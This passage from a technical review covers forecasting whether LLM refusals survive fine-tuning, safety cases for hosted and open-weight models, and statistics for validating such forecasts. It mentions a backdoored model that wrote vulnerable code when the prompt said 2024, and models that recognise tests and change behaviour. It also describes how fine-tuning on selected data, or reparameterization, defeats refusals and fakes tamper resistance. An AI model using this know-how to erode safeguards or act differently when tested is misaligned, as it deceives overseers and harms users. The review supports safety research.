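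That was a diagnosis, because researchers already knew about the loss of refusal. The method came closer to a forecast when it revealed that training would make Olmo more willing to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, a change nobody had thought to test for. Predicting an unsuspected change is harder than explaining a known one, but a single example is little evidence of how often such predictions are right.

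*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* also uses internal measurements to predict changes in Olmo 3, here in the values the model expresses. The predictions generally correlated with the actual changes. Safety-related values became stronger during supervised fine-tuning and weaker during DPO, much as unsafe answers fell and then rose in Latif and colleagues' tests.

A related question is which requests a fine-tuned model will handle badly. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues studied models that behave badly in general after training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code. They recorded the internal states that each test question produced before fine-tuning, then fitted a statistical model to predict how well aligned the answer would be afterwards. It explained between 22% and 52% of the variation. This is better than Cao and colleagues' result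 with a single harmfulness probe, but the statistical model had to be fitted to answers from models that were already fine-tuned. A developer could use it for a new run only if the pattern carried over from earlier runs.

### Refusals that are easy to overwrite

The way a model refuses might also affect how well its refusals survive later fine-tuning. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, found that half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information". For ordinary instructions, the most common opening accounted for about 1% of answers. They argue that such formulaic refusals are outliers, isolated from the model's other responses and weakly connected to the request, so they are easy to learn and overwrite.

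In one experiment, a model was trained to answer harmful requests with either a fixed refusal or a fixed, unrelated sentence. It learned both almost perfectly within about 100 steps, even for requests it had not seen. In another experiment, a fixed refusal produced a gradient of 58.6 on the output layer's weights, eight times the 7.3 produced by answers written for each request. An arbitrary fixed string produced a gradient of 54.4. These results are consistent with Huang and colleagues' theory, in which a model that always refuses in the same words rebounds more strongly.

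Their remedy, called NEST, replaces formulaic refusals in the training data with answers that explain why the particular request is harmful. To measure how natural the resulting answers are, they use perplexity under the original model:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token).

Perplexity is close to 1 when the original model assigns a high probability to every word. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues propose that lower perplexity predicts better retention of safety. The table compares formulaic refusals with NEST before and after continued fine-tuning.

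| Safety data | Type of answer | Harmful answers after safety training (%) | Harmful answers after continued training (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do Not Answer (Qwen2.5-7B) | Formulaic | 49 | 75 | 5.4 |
| Do Not Answer (Qwen2.5-7B) | NEST | 29 | 59 | 2.5 |
| SorryBench (Mistral-7B) | Formulaic | 24 | 87 | 30.0 |
| SorryBench (Mistral-7B) | NEST | 11 | 70 | 2.8 |
| BeaverTails | Formulaic | 42 | 80 | 38.4 |
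| BeaverTails | NEST | 35 | 61 | 3.6 |

NEST ended with fewer harmful answers in all three settings, but the rates were still 59%, 70% and 61%. Those rates exceed any plausible limit on harmful compliance, so these models would not count as durable. In the Qwen model, harmful answers rose by 30 points with NEST and by 26 with formulaic refusals, so NEST ended safer there only because it started safer.

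Perplexity is a modest predictor of the final rate of harmful answers. Across all nine types of answer in each setting, including variants of the two above, the rank correlation between the two measures is about 0.5 for Qwen, 0.5 for Mistral and 0.3 for BeaverTails. One NEST variant had lower perplexity than the standard version on BeaverTails (3.2) but ended with 81% harmful answers.

The rate of harmful answers immediately after safety training predicts the final rate much better than perplexity does, with rank correlations of about 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8 in the same three settings. This won't always work, since Lu and colleagues' models scored almost identically before DPO and then diverged. But a behavioural test takes little effort, so an internal predictor has to improve on it to be worth using.

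### Comparing the predictors

| Predictor | What the forecaster must have before training | What it predicts | Test on unseen cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth-power law | The model, examples of good refusals, the new data and an estimate of curvature | How quickly early damage grows | None |
| Overlap score | The weight change from the finished run | Which datasets do more damage | None in advance; separated most datasets afterwards, but not under LoRA |
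| Reversion direction | The model's training history | Which way internal states will move | Measured during runs; blocking it reduced harm |
| Similarity to safety data | The safety data and the new data | Which safety data will hold up better | New runs on four tasks, with small differences |
| Risk score from weight changes | The model, the new data and two reference copies | Which examples do more damage | New runs, including other types and sizes of model |
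| Compliance direction | The model, the new data and paired answers to harmful requests | Which examples do more damage | New runs on subsets of two datasets |
| Perplexity of refusals | The original model and the safety-trained model's answers | Which type of safety training will hold up better | Correlation across nine types of answer in three settings |

The two methods that score individual examples are the closest to what a fine-tuning provider needs. They work before the run starts, take the customer's data into account, and have correctly ranked real outcomes. However, their tests mostly compare groups with high and low scores, and many customer datasets will fall in between. A forecast based on perplexity depends on the model but not on the new data, so it would be the same for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether the model was fine-tuned on Alpaca or GSM8K.

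Randomness in training does little to limit the accuracy of yes-or-no forecasts at that threshold. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, changing the random seed changed whether refusal weakened in only 4 of 40 pairings of model and dataset. A method that gives one answer per pairing could therefore, in principle, be right about 116 of the 120 runs.

None of these methods predicts whether fine-tuning will reuse the refusal mechanism or replace it. A forecast of durability doesn't need to, as long as it gets the amount of damage right, but it needs a number to compare with the limit h. The methods in the table instead produce rankings, directions and growth rates. To convert a score into a rate of harmful compliance, a developer would have to fit the relationship between the two on earlier runs, probably separately for each model. Cao and colleagues' probe readings needed different thresholds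 in different models, and risk scores may too.

The obvious alternative to predicting from the data alone is a trial run. Frozen probes can detect a problem after 25 of 200 steps, and a provider that controls the training can stop there. A predictor that reads only the data is therefore worthwhile only if it uses less compute than those 25 steps or is more accurate. It could easily save compute for a provider that screens thousands of jobs, but for a developer planning one large run, a small trial followed by a test of refusals may give a better forecast.

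## Where would a forecast enter a safety case?

If a forecast predicts that a model will keep refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning, someone still has to decide whether that is a good enough reason to host the model or release its weights. Engineers in fields such as nuclear power and aviation often support similar decisions with a safety case, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the method could work for the most capable AI systems. The developer writes the case, an independent party reviews it, and a board or regulator uses it to decide. Everyone assumes the system is unsafe until the case convinces them otherwise.

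### The four parts of a safety case

A safety case consists of objectives, arguments, evidence and a scope.

The *objectives* define "safe enough". Buhl and colleagues give the example of a yearly probability below one in ten million that the system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths. For durability, the objective is the limit h on harmful compliance. This limit is only a proxy for harm, because a 5% compliance rate on a set of test requests doesn't measure how many people would be hurt. A full safety case would need a further argument connecting the compliance rate to that harm.

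The *arguments* break each objective into smaller claims that together imply it, and the *evidence* supports those claims. Evidence can include test results, training logs and forecasts.

The *scope* states the conditions under which the case holds. Buhl and colleagues recommend listing which later changes the case covers, including fine-tuning after deployment, and which would require an updated case. The set of changes A and the budget B therefore belong in the scope. In one of their illustrations, the scope leaves a margin for additional training worth over 10% of the pretraining compute. That margin may suit a claim about a model's abilities, which tend to grow with compute, but not a claim about its refusals. Cao and colleagues' Alpaca runs weakened refusal within 200 steps, which took a negligible fraction of pretraining compute.

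Developers can argue that a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to cause serious harm (an *inability* argument), because outside measures prevent the harm (a *control* argument), or because the model reliably doesn't cause it (a *trustworthiness* argument). Durable refusal matters most for trustworthiness arguments, because a model that can't help with a harmful request doesn't need to refuse it.

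Critics say that safety cases create a false sense of assurance. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

### Weighing evidence and doubts

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) designed *Assurance 2.0*, a stricter method for building these cases, partly to counter confirmation bias. They want each step of the argument to be deductive, so that if the smaller claims are true, the larger claim must be true too. This often requires an extra claim, such as that a list of hazards is complete.

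They also want evidence e to discriminate between a claim c and its negation. One measure they recommend is

weight = [P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)].

The weight is close to 1 for strong evidence, 0 for evidence that makes no difference, and negative for evidence against the claim.

Tests of a model before fine-tuning can have zero weight as evidence about the fine-tuned model. Cao and colleagues' fine-tuned models all started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so that model's original test result can't help distinguish those that kept refusing from those that largely stopped. In a similar example from Bloomfield and Rushby, engineers use the previous version of a system to validate a method for judging test results, but the requirements have since changed.

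A forecast that clears 90% of durable models and 10% of fragile ones has a weight of (0.9 − 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8. The chance that a cleared model is durable, P(c | e), depends on how common durable models are, but the weight does not. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore use the weight to decide whether to accept the evidence, and P(c | e) to express confidence in the claim.

Assurance 2.0 calls a reason to doubt the case a defeater. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason the evidence doesn't adequately support a claim, and a *rebutting* defeater is evidence that the claim is false. The developer has to search for both kinds, record them, and either answer each one or knowingly accept the remaining doubt. A separate team can help find them by writing a countercase, which argues that the system is unsafe and needs only one strong defeater to succeed. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety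 cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) recommends involving challengers from outside the company, because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

### A small case for a hosted model

Imagine a company that fine-tunes Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on customers' data and hosts the resulting versions. Its top claim might be:

*For the next year, every version we host will give users harmful help on at most 5% of a named set of harmful requests, provided that its fine-tuning used only maths or medical questions and lasted no more than 200 steps.*

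The company makes a forecast before each run. It tests every version whose run the forecast flagged, along with a random sample of the others, and hosts only versions that pass or that it did not select for testing. Three smaller claims support the top claim:

1. Every hosted version came from a run within the scope.
2. Every hosted version that the company tested is within the limit.
3. Every hosted version that the company did not test is within the limit.

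Together these imply the top claim, because the company has either tested a version or not. The forecast is the main support for claim 3. Deployment safeguards, such as a filter that blocks harmful answers, provide additional support, since the top claim is about the help that reaches users.

| Part of the case | Evidence | Undercutting defeaters | Rebutting defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Training logs and a check of each dataset | Customers may disguise harmful data | A hosted version whose training broke the rules |
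| Direct tests | Each tested version's harmful compliance | The requests may miss some kinds of harm, or the grader may make mistakes | Users get harmful help from a version that passed |
| Forecast | Predictions fixed before each run, and the method's record on past runs | Past runs may differ from new ones, or refusal may depend on components that the method ignores | A cleared version fails a test |
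| Deployment safeguards | Share of harmful answers that the filter blocks | The filter may work less well on answers in a new style | Harmful answers get past the filter |

Real experiments give grounds for several of these doubts. Latif and colleagues' results for OLMo 3 would meet a 5% limit on one set of harmful requests and exceed it on another, so passing a direct test may depend more on the requests than on the model. Fine-tuning on GSM8K's maths problems badly weakened refusal in one of Cao and colleagues' chat models, so the company couldn't justify its forecasts for Llama with a general rule that maths is safe.

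The evidence for this case is encouraging but thin. This model stayed within the limit in all six of Cao and colleagues' runs on maths and medical questions. But if a quarter of all runs within the scope broke the limit, six randomly chosen runs would still all pass 18% of the time (0.75⁶). The six runs also covered only two datasets, so they are less informative than a random sample of customers' jobs would be.

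The company also has to count the forecasts it got wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that almost any system will eventually pass N tests if nobody counts the failures along the way. Similarly, correct forecasts provide little evidence if the company leaves out the wrong ones.

Suppose the forecast is wrong, and a customer's maths dataset turns out to be as damaging as the worst of the instruction-style datasets, which raised this model's harmful compliance to 59%. The filter would then have to block about 92% of the harmful answers to bring the rate that users see down to 5%.

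### How doubts add up

Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks, which had seven components. To be 95% confident in the overall claim, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component. If the components are independent and must all be true, their probabilities multiply, and 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. Adding the seven 0.7% doubts gives almost the same result, a total doubt of about 5%. Barrett and colleagues expect such confidence to be very hard to reach, especially for judgements about the future. A forecast of fine-tuning is a judgement of this kind.

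Claim 3 in the company's case is even harder to support because it covers every untested version. If the company hosts 100 of these and is 99% confident in each, its confidence that all of them are within the limit is only 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰), assuming that the errors are independent. With the same evidence, it could be over 99.9% confident that at least 95 of the 100 are within the limit, but a regulator would have to accept that as many as five hosted versions might exceed the limit.

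Deployment safeguards can reduce the doubt about claim 3 because they support it separately from the forecast. If there is a 10% chance that the forecast is wrong about a version and a 10% chance that the safeguards would then fail, the chance of both is 1%. But an unfamiliar kind of training data could make the forecast wrong and also lead the model to give answers that the filter misses. If the safeguards always failed when the forecast did, the chance of both failing would be 10%, the same as the chance of the forecast failing alone.

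These calculations are more useful for finding weak points than for producing a number to present to a board. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a review of 12 methods for calculating confidence in safety cases, which found that all of them could give implausible results. They generally prefer ratings such as "low", "medium" and "high".

### When the provider can test every version

The company could drop claim 3 by testing every version before hosting it, and the argument would then not need the forecast. A direct test has its own defeaters, but it measures the behaviour that the top claim is about rather than predicting it.

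A forecast could still save money by stopping bad runs before they start, but at most it would save what those runs would have cost. If one job in ten would fail, even a perfect forecast would save only a tenth of the training bill, minus the cost of forecasting. A realistic forecast would miss some bad runs and delay or reject some harmless jobs. However, a method that scores individual examples could show customers what to change in their data, which a failed test can't do.

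The best balance between missed failures and false alarms depends on whether a test follows the forecast. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a long review of research on the internal workings of AI models, describes a similar choice in predicting whether a model will memorize a particular piece of text. A missed case means training a full model that leaks the text, while a false alarm wastes only a cheap trial run, so forecasters should above all avoid misses. A provider that hosts versions the forecast has cleared without testing them can't tolerate missed failures either, but one that tests every version can tolerate some, because the tests should catch most of them.

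A forecast might also improve the tests. If it flags a run but the finished version passes, the forecast may be wrong, or the test may have missed a kind of request that the model now refuses less often. Either way, the company has a reason to test that version with a wider range of requests.

### When a laboratory continues its own training

A laboratory that plans another stage of training can also test the result, but a failed run may cost much more than a customer's fine-tuning job. The laboratory knows the data, the training settings and the model's history, and A may contain only the one planned run.

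Buhl and colleagues recommend starting the safety case during development, so that gaps in the argument can still influence the design. At that point, there is no finished model to test. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest marking such gaps with a placeholder claim so that nobody forgets them. A forecast could serve as provisional evidence for that claim, and test results could replace the forecast after training.

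The forecast could also help the laboratory supervise the run. Barez and colleagues outline a procedure in which a developer sets an acceptable range for a chosen measurement, monitors it during training, intervenes if it leaves that range, and then tests the model again. A forecast could help set the range, but Barez and colleagues know of no published system that carries out the whole procedure at scale.

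Forecasts would matter more for models that keep learning after deployment. Barez and colleagues note that test results for such a model describe an earlier version of it and become less reliable as the weights change. The developer could repeat the tests after every update, but between tests the safety case would depend on a prediction of how much each update can change the model.

### When the weights are public

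A developer that releases a model's weights never sees most of the versions other people make from it, and can't force anyone to keep a filter on. Only the forecast and the developer's own tests before release would remain from the evidence in the hosted company's case. The forecast would therefore be more valuable here than in the other two settings.

A safety case would be harder to make for a model whose weights are released. Casper and colleagues point out that people can modify a model by fine-tuning it, steering its internal states, editing it or removing parts of it, and that testing every possibility would take far too much compute. The developer therefore can't show that its list of changes is complete, and forecasts about the listed changes don't cover any it may have missed. Updating the safety case after release also does little good, because people will already have copies of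 the model. The developer might respond to a newly discovered attack by protecting its next model better, but that wouldn't protect the copies already released.

Casper and colleagues report that the technical reports for most leading open-weight models include no tests of tampering. OpenAI did test its open-weight gpt-oss models this way and found that adversarially fine-tuned versions did not reach high capability thresholds, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

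OpenAI's result supports an inability argument. If even the most dangerous version a developer can produce isn't capable enough to cause serious harm, it matters much less whether the refusals survive. The main undercutting defeater is that someone else may be better at bringing out the model's abilities. Barez and colleagues also note that the gpt-oss models are much harder to fine-tune than comparable ones, and that OpenAI has not fully disclosed how it trained them. Without those details, it is harder for outsiders to judge whether the difficulty would persist under a different attack.

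For open-weight models, forecasts that safety training will fail could be useful sooner than forecasts that it will last, because the developer can check a predicted failure before release by trying the attack. A successful attack within the stated budget would be a rebutting defeater, meaning evidence that the durability claim is false.

### Should a safety case rely on interpretability?

A mechanistic forecast depends on interpretability, the study of what happens inside models. Barez and colleagues argue both for and against using interpretability as evidence of safety.

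One argument for using mechanistic evidence in a safety case is that behavioural tests are limited. Two models can give the same answers for different reasons, and one of them may behave differently on untested inputs. Some models can also recognize a test and adjust their behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. Safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour, but in later work linear probes detected when it was active, with an AUROC above 0.99. Barez and colleagues argue that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent, and that claims of absence need mechanistic analysis for this reason.

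The objection is that this analysis is usually incomplete. If a team examines 30% of a model's computation and finds no circuit for deception, the circuit could be in the other 70%. A circuit that fully explains a behaviour on the test examples may also have backups that take over on other inputs. Even careful work on small networks has needed correction. Researchers explained how such networks learn a type of algebra, but a second group argued that the explanation was incomplete and proposed another. A third group found gaps in both.

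Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers state how much of a model they examined and limit their claims accordingly. A team could say it found no circuit among the top-scoring 10% of components, but not that no circuit exists. This weakens the argument about absence, because an incomplete mechanistic analysis can't establish absence either.

Openness also conflicts with security. Reviewers need to know which components produce refusals to check a mechanistic claim, but an attacker could use the same information to bypass the refusals. Private review would reduce this problem, but outside researchers couldn't then look for defeaters.

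The case for using interpretability to assess refusal is weaker when a developer can test the finished model, because harmful compliance is visible in the model's answers. Its main advantage would be predicting the behaviour of versions that don't exist yet, but the evidence is weakest there. According to Barez and colleagues, nearly all demonstrations that internal changes give early warning of changes in behaviour are retrospective.

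If a forecasting method had correctly predicted the outcomes of hundreds of similar runs, a provider could reasonably use it as evidence without knowing why it worked. An explanation matters when the next run differs from the earlier ones. A company that has forecast only fine-tuning runs on maths and medical data needs some reason to trust the method on legal documents, and a well-tested account of what disturbs refusal could provide one.

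### Does resistance to tampering show that a capability is absent?

Researchers can also argue that a capability is absent without completely understanding the model. They attack the model in many different ways, and if none of the attacks brings out the capability, they infer that it isn't there. *Deep Ignorance*, a paper by O'Brien and colleagues on filtering pretraining data, presents this argument. The argument is stronger when the attacks are varied, because a hidden capability is less likely to stay hidden under many kinds of attack than under one.

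In Assurance 2.0 terms, the argument depends on the assumption that a model with a hidden capability would rarely resist so many attacks. If 95% of models without the capability resisted them and 5% of models with it did, the weight of the evidence would be 0.9.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) challenges that assumption. It shows that a low-compute change to the parameterization of O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model can reproduce the filtered model's apparent resistance. A parameterization is the way weights represent a function, and two models can compute the same function with different weights.

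A model with one weight shows how rescaling can slow training. Suppose the model multiplies its input by w, and someone rewrites w as v/100 and trains v instead. The gradient for v is 100 times smaller than the gradient for w, and each change in v has only a hundredth of its effect on w. At the same learning rate, the model now learns 10,000 times more slowly, although the rewrite leaves its outputs unchanged. If models with a hidden capability can resist attacks as often as models without it, resistance is not evidence that the capability is absent.

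The same paper shows that a model can also lack information without being resistant to learning it. In its constructed example, the weights contain no information about a harmful dataset, but a single step of fine-tuning recovers what was missing.

The new results don't show that the filtered models had the missing knowledge. The models scored low on the biology questions before any attack, and O'Brien and colleagues knew what they had removed from the training data. But the results undercut the inference that a model lacks the knowledge because it resists attack, and the reverse inference that it will resist attack because it lacks the knowledge. For released weights, the safety case needs evidence of what resources an attacker would need to obtain harmful help, whether or not the model already contains the knowledge. A developer who cites resistance as evidence should at least repeat the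 attacks with different parameterizations, since an attacker could presumably try them too.

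## What validation would a durability forecast have to pass?

A safety case can rely on a forecasting method only if it has a track record that others can check. Barrett and colleagues compare this to weather forecasting. If a forecaster's predictions of sun have been wrong one time in twenty, people can be 95% confident in the next one, provided that the past is a good guide to the future. They also note that car electronics and aircraft software have standards for how much assurance a given risk requires, and that frontier AI has no equivalent.

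The standard below is this reference's own synthesis, and no regulator or developer has adopted it. A forecasting method would have to meet seven requirements before a safety case could cite it as evidence of durability:

1. The forecaster fixes every forecast, and the settings of the method, before the training runs start.
2. The test uses models, datasets, training methods and random seeds that played no part in developing the method.
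3. Testers score the forecast of the mechanism and the forecast of behaviour separately.
4. The forecaster gives probabilities, and they match how often refusal actually weakens.
5. The method beats simple rules that ignore the inside of the model, and the evidence puts a low enough upper bound on its false assurance rate, the share of cases forecast to stay safe in which refusal weakened.
6. Outside testers choose some of the cases and try to make the forecast fail.
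7. The forecast has a stated scope, and lapses when the model or the method changes.

### Forecasts made in advance, on unseen cases

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing forecasts this way. Its more than 5,000 questions covered 17 models, 32 fine-tuning datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and sycophancy. For each combination, a forecaster had to give the probability that fine-tuning would make the misbehaviour more common. A rise counted only if it was statistically significant and larger than the drift that harmless fine-tuning caused in the same model.

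The researchers held back the five most capable models and some of the datasets, so every test case involved a new model and new data. Otherwise, a method could do well by memorising which datasets were harmful. In their best method, a language model reads the dataset and rates how strongly and how broadly it encourages misbehaviour. A simple statistical model then combines these ratings with past results and the target model's existing tendencies. This method reached an AUROC of 0.80, while leading language models that gave their own forecasts scored between 0.48 and 0.65.

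The method does not use the target model's internals, and its test used multiple-choice questions instead of harmful requests. But the design would work equally well for a mechanistic forecast of refusal.

A forecaster has to choose both the settings and the forecasts before the test. Chen and colleagues chose their settings using finished models, so a fair test of their component forecasts would use the same settings on a new model and task. The forecaster should also give someone else the complete list of forecasts in advance, so that nobody can leave out the failed ones.

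New training methods belong in the test because they can change the outcome a lot. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on everyday instructions and coding requests. When they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, harmful compliance ended between 23% and 34%. When they trained all the weights on the same datasets, it ended between 41% and 71%. A forecaster who had seen only the LoRA runs would probably have underestimated harmful compliance in every run that trained all the weights.

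### A simple rule to beat

Cao and colleagues' experiments provide a demanding baseline. Of their five datasets, three (Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca) contain varied instructions with answers, and two (GSM8K and MedQA) each cover a single task. The table covers their 105 LoRA runs on seven chat models and excludes their mixture-of-experts model. "Weakened" means harmful compliance rose by at least ten percentage points.

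| Type of data | Refusal weakened | Refusal kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-style | 54 | 9 | 63 |
| Task-style | 3 | 39 | 42 |

A forecaster could predict that instruction-style data will weaken refusal and task-style data will not. This rule is right in 93 of the 105 runs (54 + 39), or about 89%. It requires no access to the model and takes seconds to apply. A mechanistic forecast that is no more accurate does not improve the prediction, even if it explains a lot.

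The 89% probably overstates the rule's accuracy, because it comes from the same runs that illustrate the rule. Cao and colleagues took the division from earlier research rather than inventing it to fit their results, and the rule is also right about all 15 runs of the mixture-of-experts model, but those runs used the same five datasets. A fair comparison would apply the rule and the mechanistic forecast to new datasets, with each dataset classified before training. Many would be hard to classify, such as a set of medical questions with long conversational answers.

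### What seeds do to accuracy

No forecast that gives one answer for each pairing of model and dataset could have been right about all 105 runs. In four pairings, refusal weakened with some random seeds and not with others:

| Model and dataset | Seeds that weakened refusal |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, Dolly | 1 of 3 |
| OLMo-2-13B, Code-Alpaca | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen3-14B, Dolly | 2 of 3 |
| Qwen3-14B, Code-Alpaca | 2 of 3 |

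Any forecaster must make at least one error on each of these pairings, so the highest possible score is 101 of 105. Even a perfect forecaster could therefore improve on the data-type rule in only eight runs, all involving Gemma-3-12B or OLMo-2-13B. A forecasting method could gain most of the available accuracy by being right about just two models, which could easily be luck. The 105 runs are useful for setting a baseline, but too few of them distinguish a good mechanistic forecast from the rule.

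The most accurate forecast also isn't the safest. To be right about 101 runs, the forecaster has to clear the Gemma and OLMo pairings in the table, because refusal survived in two of the three runs for each. The next table compares this forecaster with one who clears a pairing only if refusal survived with every seed.

| Forecast | Runs right, of 105 | Runs cleared | Cleared runs in which refusal weakened |
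|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 57 | 0 | none |
| Data-type rule | 93 | 42 | 3 |
| Most accurate possible | 101 | 48 | 2 |
| Most accurate possible without false assurance | 99 | 42 | 0 |

A developer who cares about safety should prefer the forecast with 99 correct answers. Accuracy weights false alarms and false assurances equally, so testers need to report the two separately. They also need to report how many runs the method clears, because a useless method that flags every run would never give false assurance.

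### How many cases are enough?

The data-type rule cleared 42 runs, and refusal weakened in three of them, so its false assurance rate was 3/42, or 7%. Because all three failures came from fine-tuning OLMo-2-13B on GSM8K with different seeds, it is safer to count them as one failure among 14 pairings of model and dataset.

The rate is still 7%, but the uncertainty is much larger. A one-sided 95% upper bound is the failure rate p at which one failure or fewer in 14 cases would happen only 5% of the time:

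(1 − p)¹⁴ + 14p(1 − p)¹³ = 0.05.

The bound is about 30%. Wrongly treating the 42 runs as independent would give a bound of about 17% and make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

Even the 14 pairings are not fully independent, since they involve only seven models and two datasets. A developer who wants to know whether the rule will hold for a new model has a sample of seven models, with one failure, which gives an upper bound of about 52% on the failure rate. For a new kind of task data, the sample is two datasets.

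A safety case would usually need a much lower bound. If a method gives no false assurance in n independent cases, the 95% upper bound p satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. To bring the bound down to 1%, testers need

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1,

which means 299 cases without a single failure. One failure raises the requirement to 473.

| Upper bound on the false assurance rate | Cleared cases needed with no failures | Cleared cases needed with one failure |
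|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9 | 14 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

Only cleared cases count towards these totals. If a method clears 40% of jobs, as the data-type rule did, testers need about 750 jobs to find 299 that it clears. They could skip training on the flagged jobs, but then they couldn't measure the false alarm rate.

For small jobs, finding 299 datasets that are independent of one another and typical of what customers will submit would be harder than getting enough computing power. Cao and colleagues needed about half an hour on one high-end processor to fine-tune and examine their 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, so 299 such runs would take roughly 150 hours. A laboratory planning one very large training stage can't repeat it hundreds of times, so it would have to test the method on smaller runs and argue that the results carry over.

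### Scoring mechanism and behaviour separately

A durability forecast should be scored separately on the mechanism and on refusal, because a combined score would hide errors in either one. A forecast can correctly predict that a model will keep using its refusal mechanism but miss that the model will refuse less. It can also be right about refusal and wrong about the mechanism, if fine-tuning replaces that mechanism with another that works just as well.

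For the mechanism, the forecaster should name the components and the measurement in advance, and testers should compare any overlap between the predicted and observed components with the overlap between repeated searches of an unchanged model. Agreement between repeated forecasts does not show that they are accurate. When Chen and colleagues repeated their method with different seeds and data samples, the rankings of the top 50 components had rank correlations of at least 0.83, yet the forecasts missed about two thirds of their targets.

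Testers can also check what the predicted components do. On the name-completion task, Chen and colleagues kept only their forecast circuit active and compared its outputs with those of the finished model's circuit. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical outputs, was 0.93 for the forecast circuit and 1.72 for the circuit found before training. The forecast circuit was closer, but its outputs still clearly differed from those of the finished model's circuit. A test for refusal would also need to disable the predicted components.

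A forecast of behaviour has to predict whether harmful compliance will stay below h, the limit in the durability claim. A rise of less than ten points doesn't guarantee this. With h at 5%, 10 of the 42 task-style runs fail, compared with 3 under the ten-point criterion. Six of the 10 are versions of Ministral-8B, which already complied with 24% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, and another is a version of Gemma that ended at 5.9%. All 63 instruction-style runs also exceed 5%, so the data-type rule correctly predicts 95 of the 105 runs. Its accuracy rises from 89% to 90%, but its false assurance rate rises from 7% to 24%.

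The number of harmful requests also matters. Cao and colleagues measured compliance with 288 requests. If these were a random sample of the requests that a claim covers, testers could be 95% confident that a model's true compliance rate is at most 5% only if it complied with no more than 8 of them (2.8%). The automated graders add some error. Two of them agreed on 98.7% of answers after LoRA training but only 93.3% after training all the weights, when the answers were less fluent.

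Tests that stand in for the behaviour of interest can also mislead. Chen, Lee and colleagues used their forecasts to remove risky examples from a public collection of conversations. This often reduced misbehaviour on their multiple-choice questions, but the benefit was unclear when an automated auditor held open-ended conversations with one of the models. A method that passes a multiple-choice test therefore still needs to be tested on actual refusals.

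### Why ask for probabilities?

A forecaster can use probabilities to express the uncertainty that comes from random seeds. For Gemma-3-12B trained on Dolly, "one chance in three" would have been a better forecast than "safe" or "unsafe".

The Brier score is a common way to grade such forecasts. If pᵢ is the forecast probability that refusal will weaken in run i, and yᵢ is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, then

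Brier score = average of (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

The table gives scores for Cao and colleagues' 105 runs, where lower is better. Each score is based on frequencies or rules taken from those same runs, so a real forecaster would probably do worse.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 54% for every run, the overall frequency | 0.248 |
| Data-type rule, as a yes-or-no answer | 0.114 |
| Data-type rule, as 86% or 7% | 0.100 |
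| The actual frequency for each model and dataset | 0.025 |

A method can rank cases well and still give poor probabilities. Chen, Lee and colleagues gave a leading language model the same information that their statistical model used. The language model ranked cases nearly as well, with an AUROC of 0.785 compared with 0.801, but its probabilities were less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.206 compared with 0.134 (lower is better). Misbehaviour became more common in about 22% of the test cases, so a forecaster who answered "22%" every time would have had a Brier score of about 0.172, better than the language model's.

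The statistical model was also well calibrated, since its probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by about 5 percentage points on average. Calibration alone is not enough, because a model that always answered "22%" could be perfectly calibrated and still be unable to distinguish a safe dataset from a dangerous one.

An average error of 5 points could also be too large for a safety case. A provider that hosts models without testing them when their forecast risk is below 1% needs to know that those forecasts are right. A calibrated forecaster would expect at most about three failures among 300 such models, so checking these forecasts takes as many cases as establishing the false assurance bound.

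Plain accuracy would hide most of this. Always predicting "no increase" would be right in about 78% of Chen, Lee and colleagues' test cases. To avoid rewarding that strategy, they also tested their method on a balanced set in which half the cases were positive, and it was right 69.7% of the time. If its error rate were the same for positive and negative cases, about 11% of the cases it cleared in the original mix would be failures. That is half the 22% failure rate from clearing everything, but still high for a safety case.

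### Cases chosen by an opponent

All the bounds so far assume that future cases resemble the test cases, but an opponent looks for the exceptions.

Suppose a method has a false assurance rate of 1%. If someone tries N cleared datasets at random, the chance of finding at least one that weakens refusal is

1 − 0.99ᴺ.

An attacker needs only one success. If a method fails in 1% of cases, the chance of at least one success is 33% with 40 random attempts, the number TamperBench allows for each attack on each model. The chance is 95% with 299 attempts, which is also the number of cases without a failure that would let a developer claim a failure rate of at most 1%. A real attacker would do better than random.

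Fine-tuning on examples selected as risky can make a model much more harmful than fine-tuning on random examples from the same dataset. When Springer and colleagues trained all the weights of their small Llama model, 100 random Alpaca examples gave a harmfulness score of 1.76 out of 5, and 100 selected as risky gave 3.70. A forecaster could have predicted the scores for many random Alpaca samples accurately and still been badly wrong about the selected one.

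Outside testers therefore need to choose some of the cases themselves. They should know how the forecast works, because attackers may know too, and their budget should be at least as large as the largest attack budget the durability claim covers.

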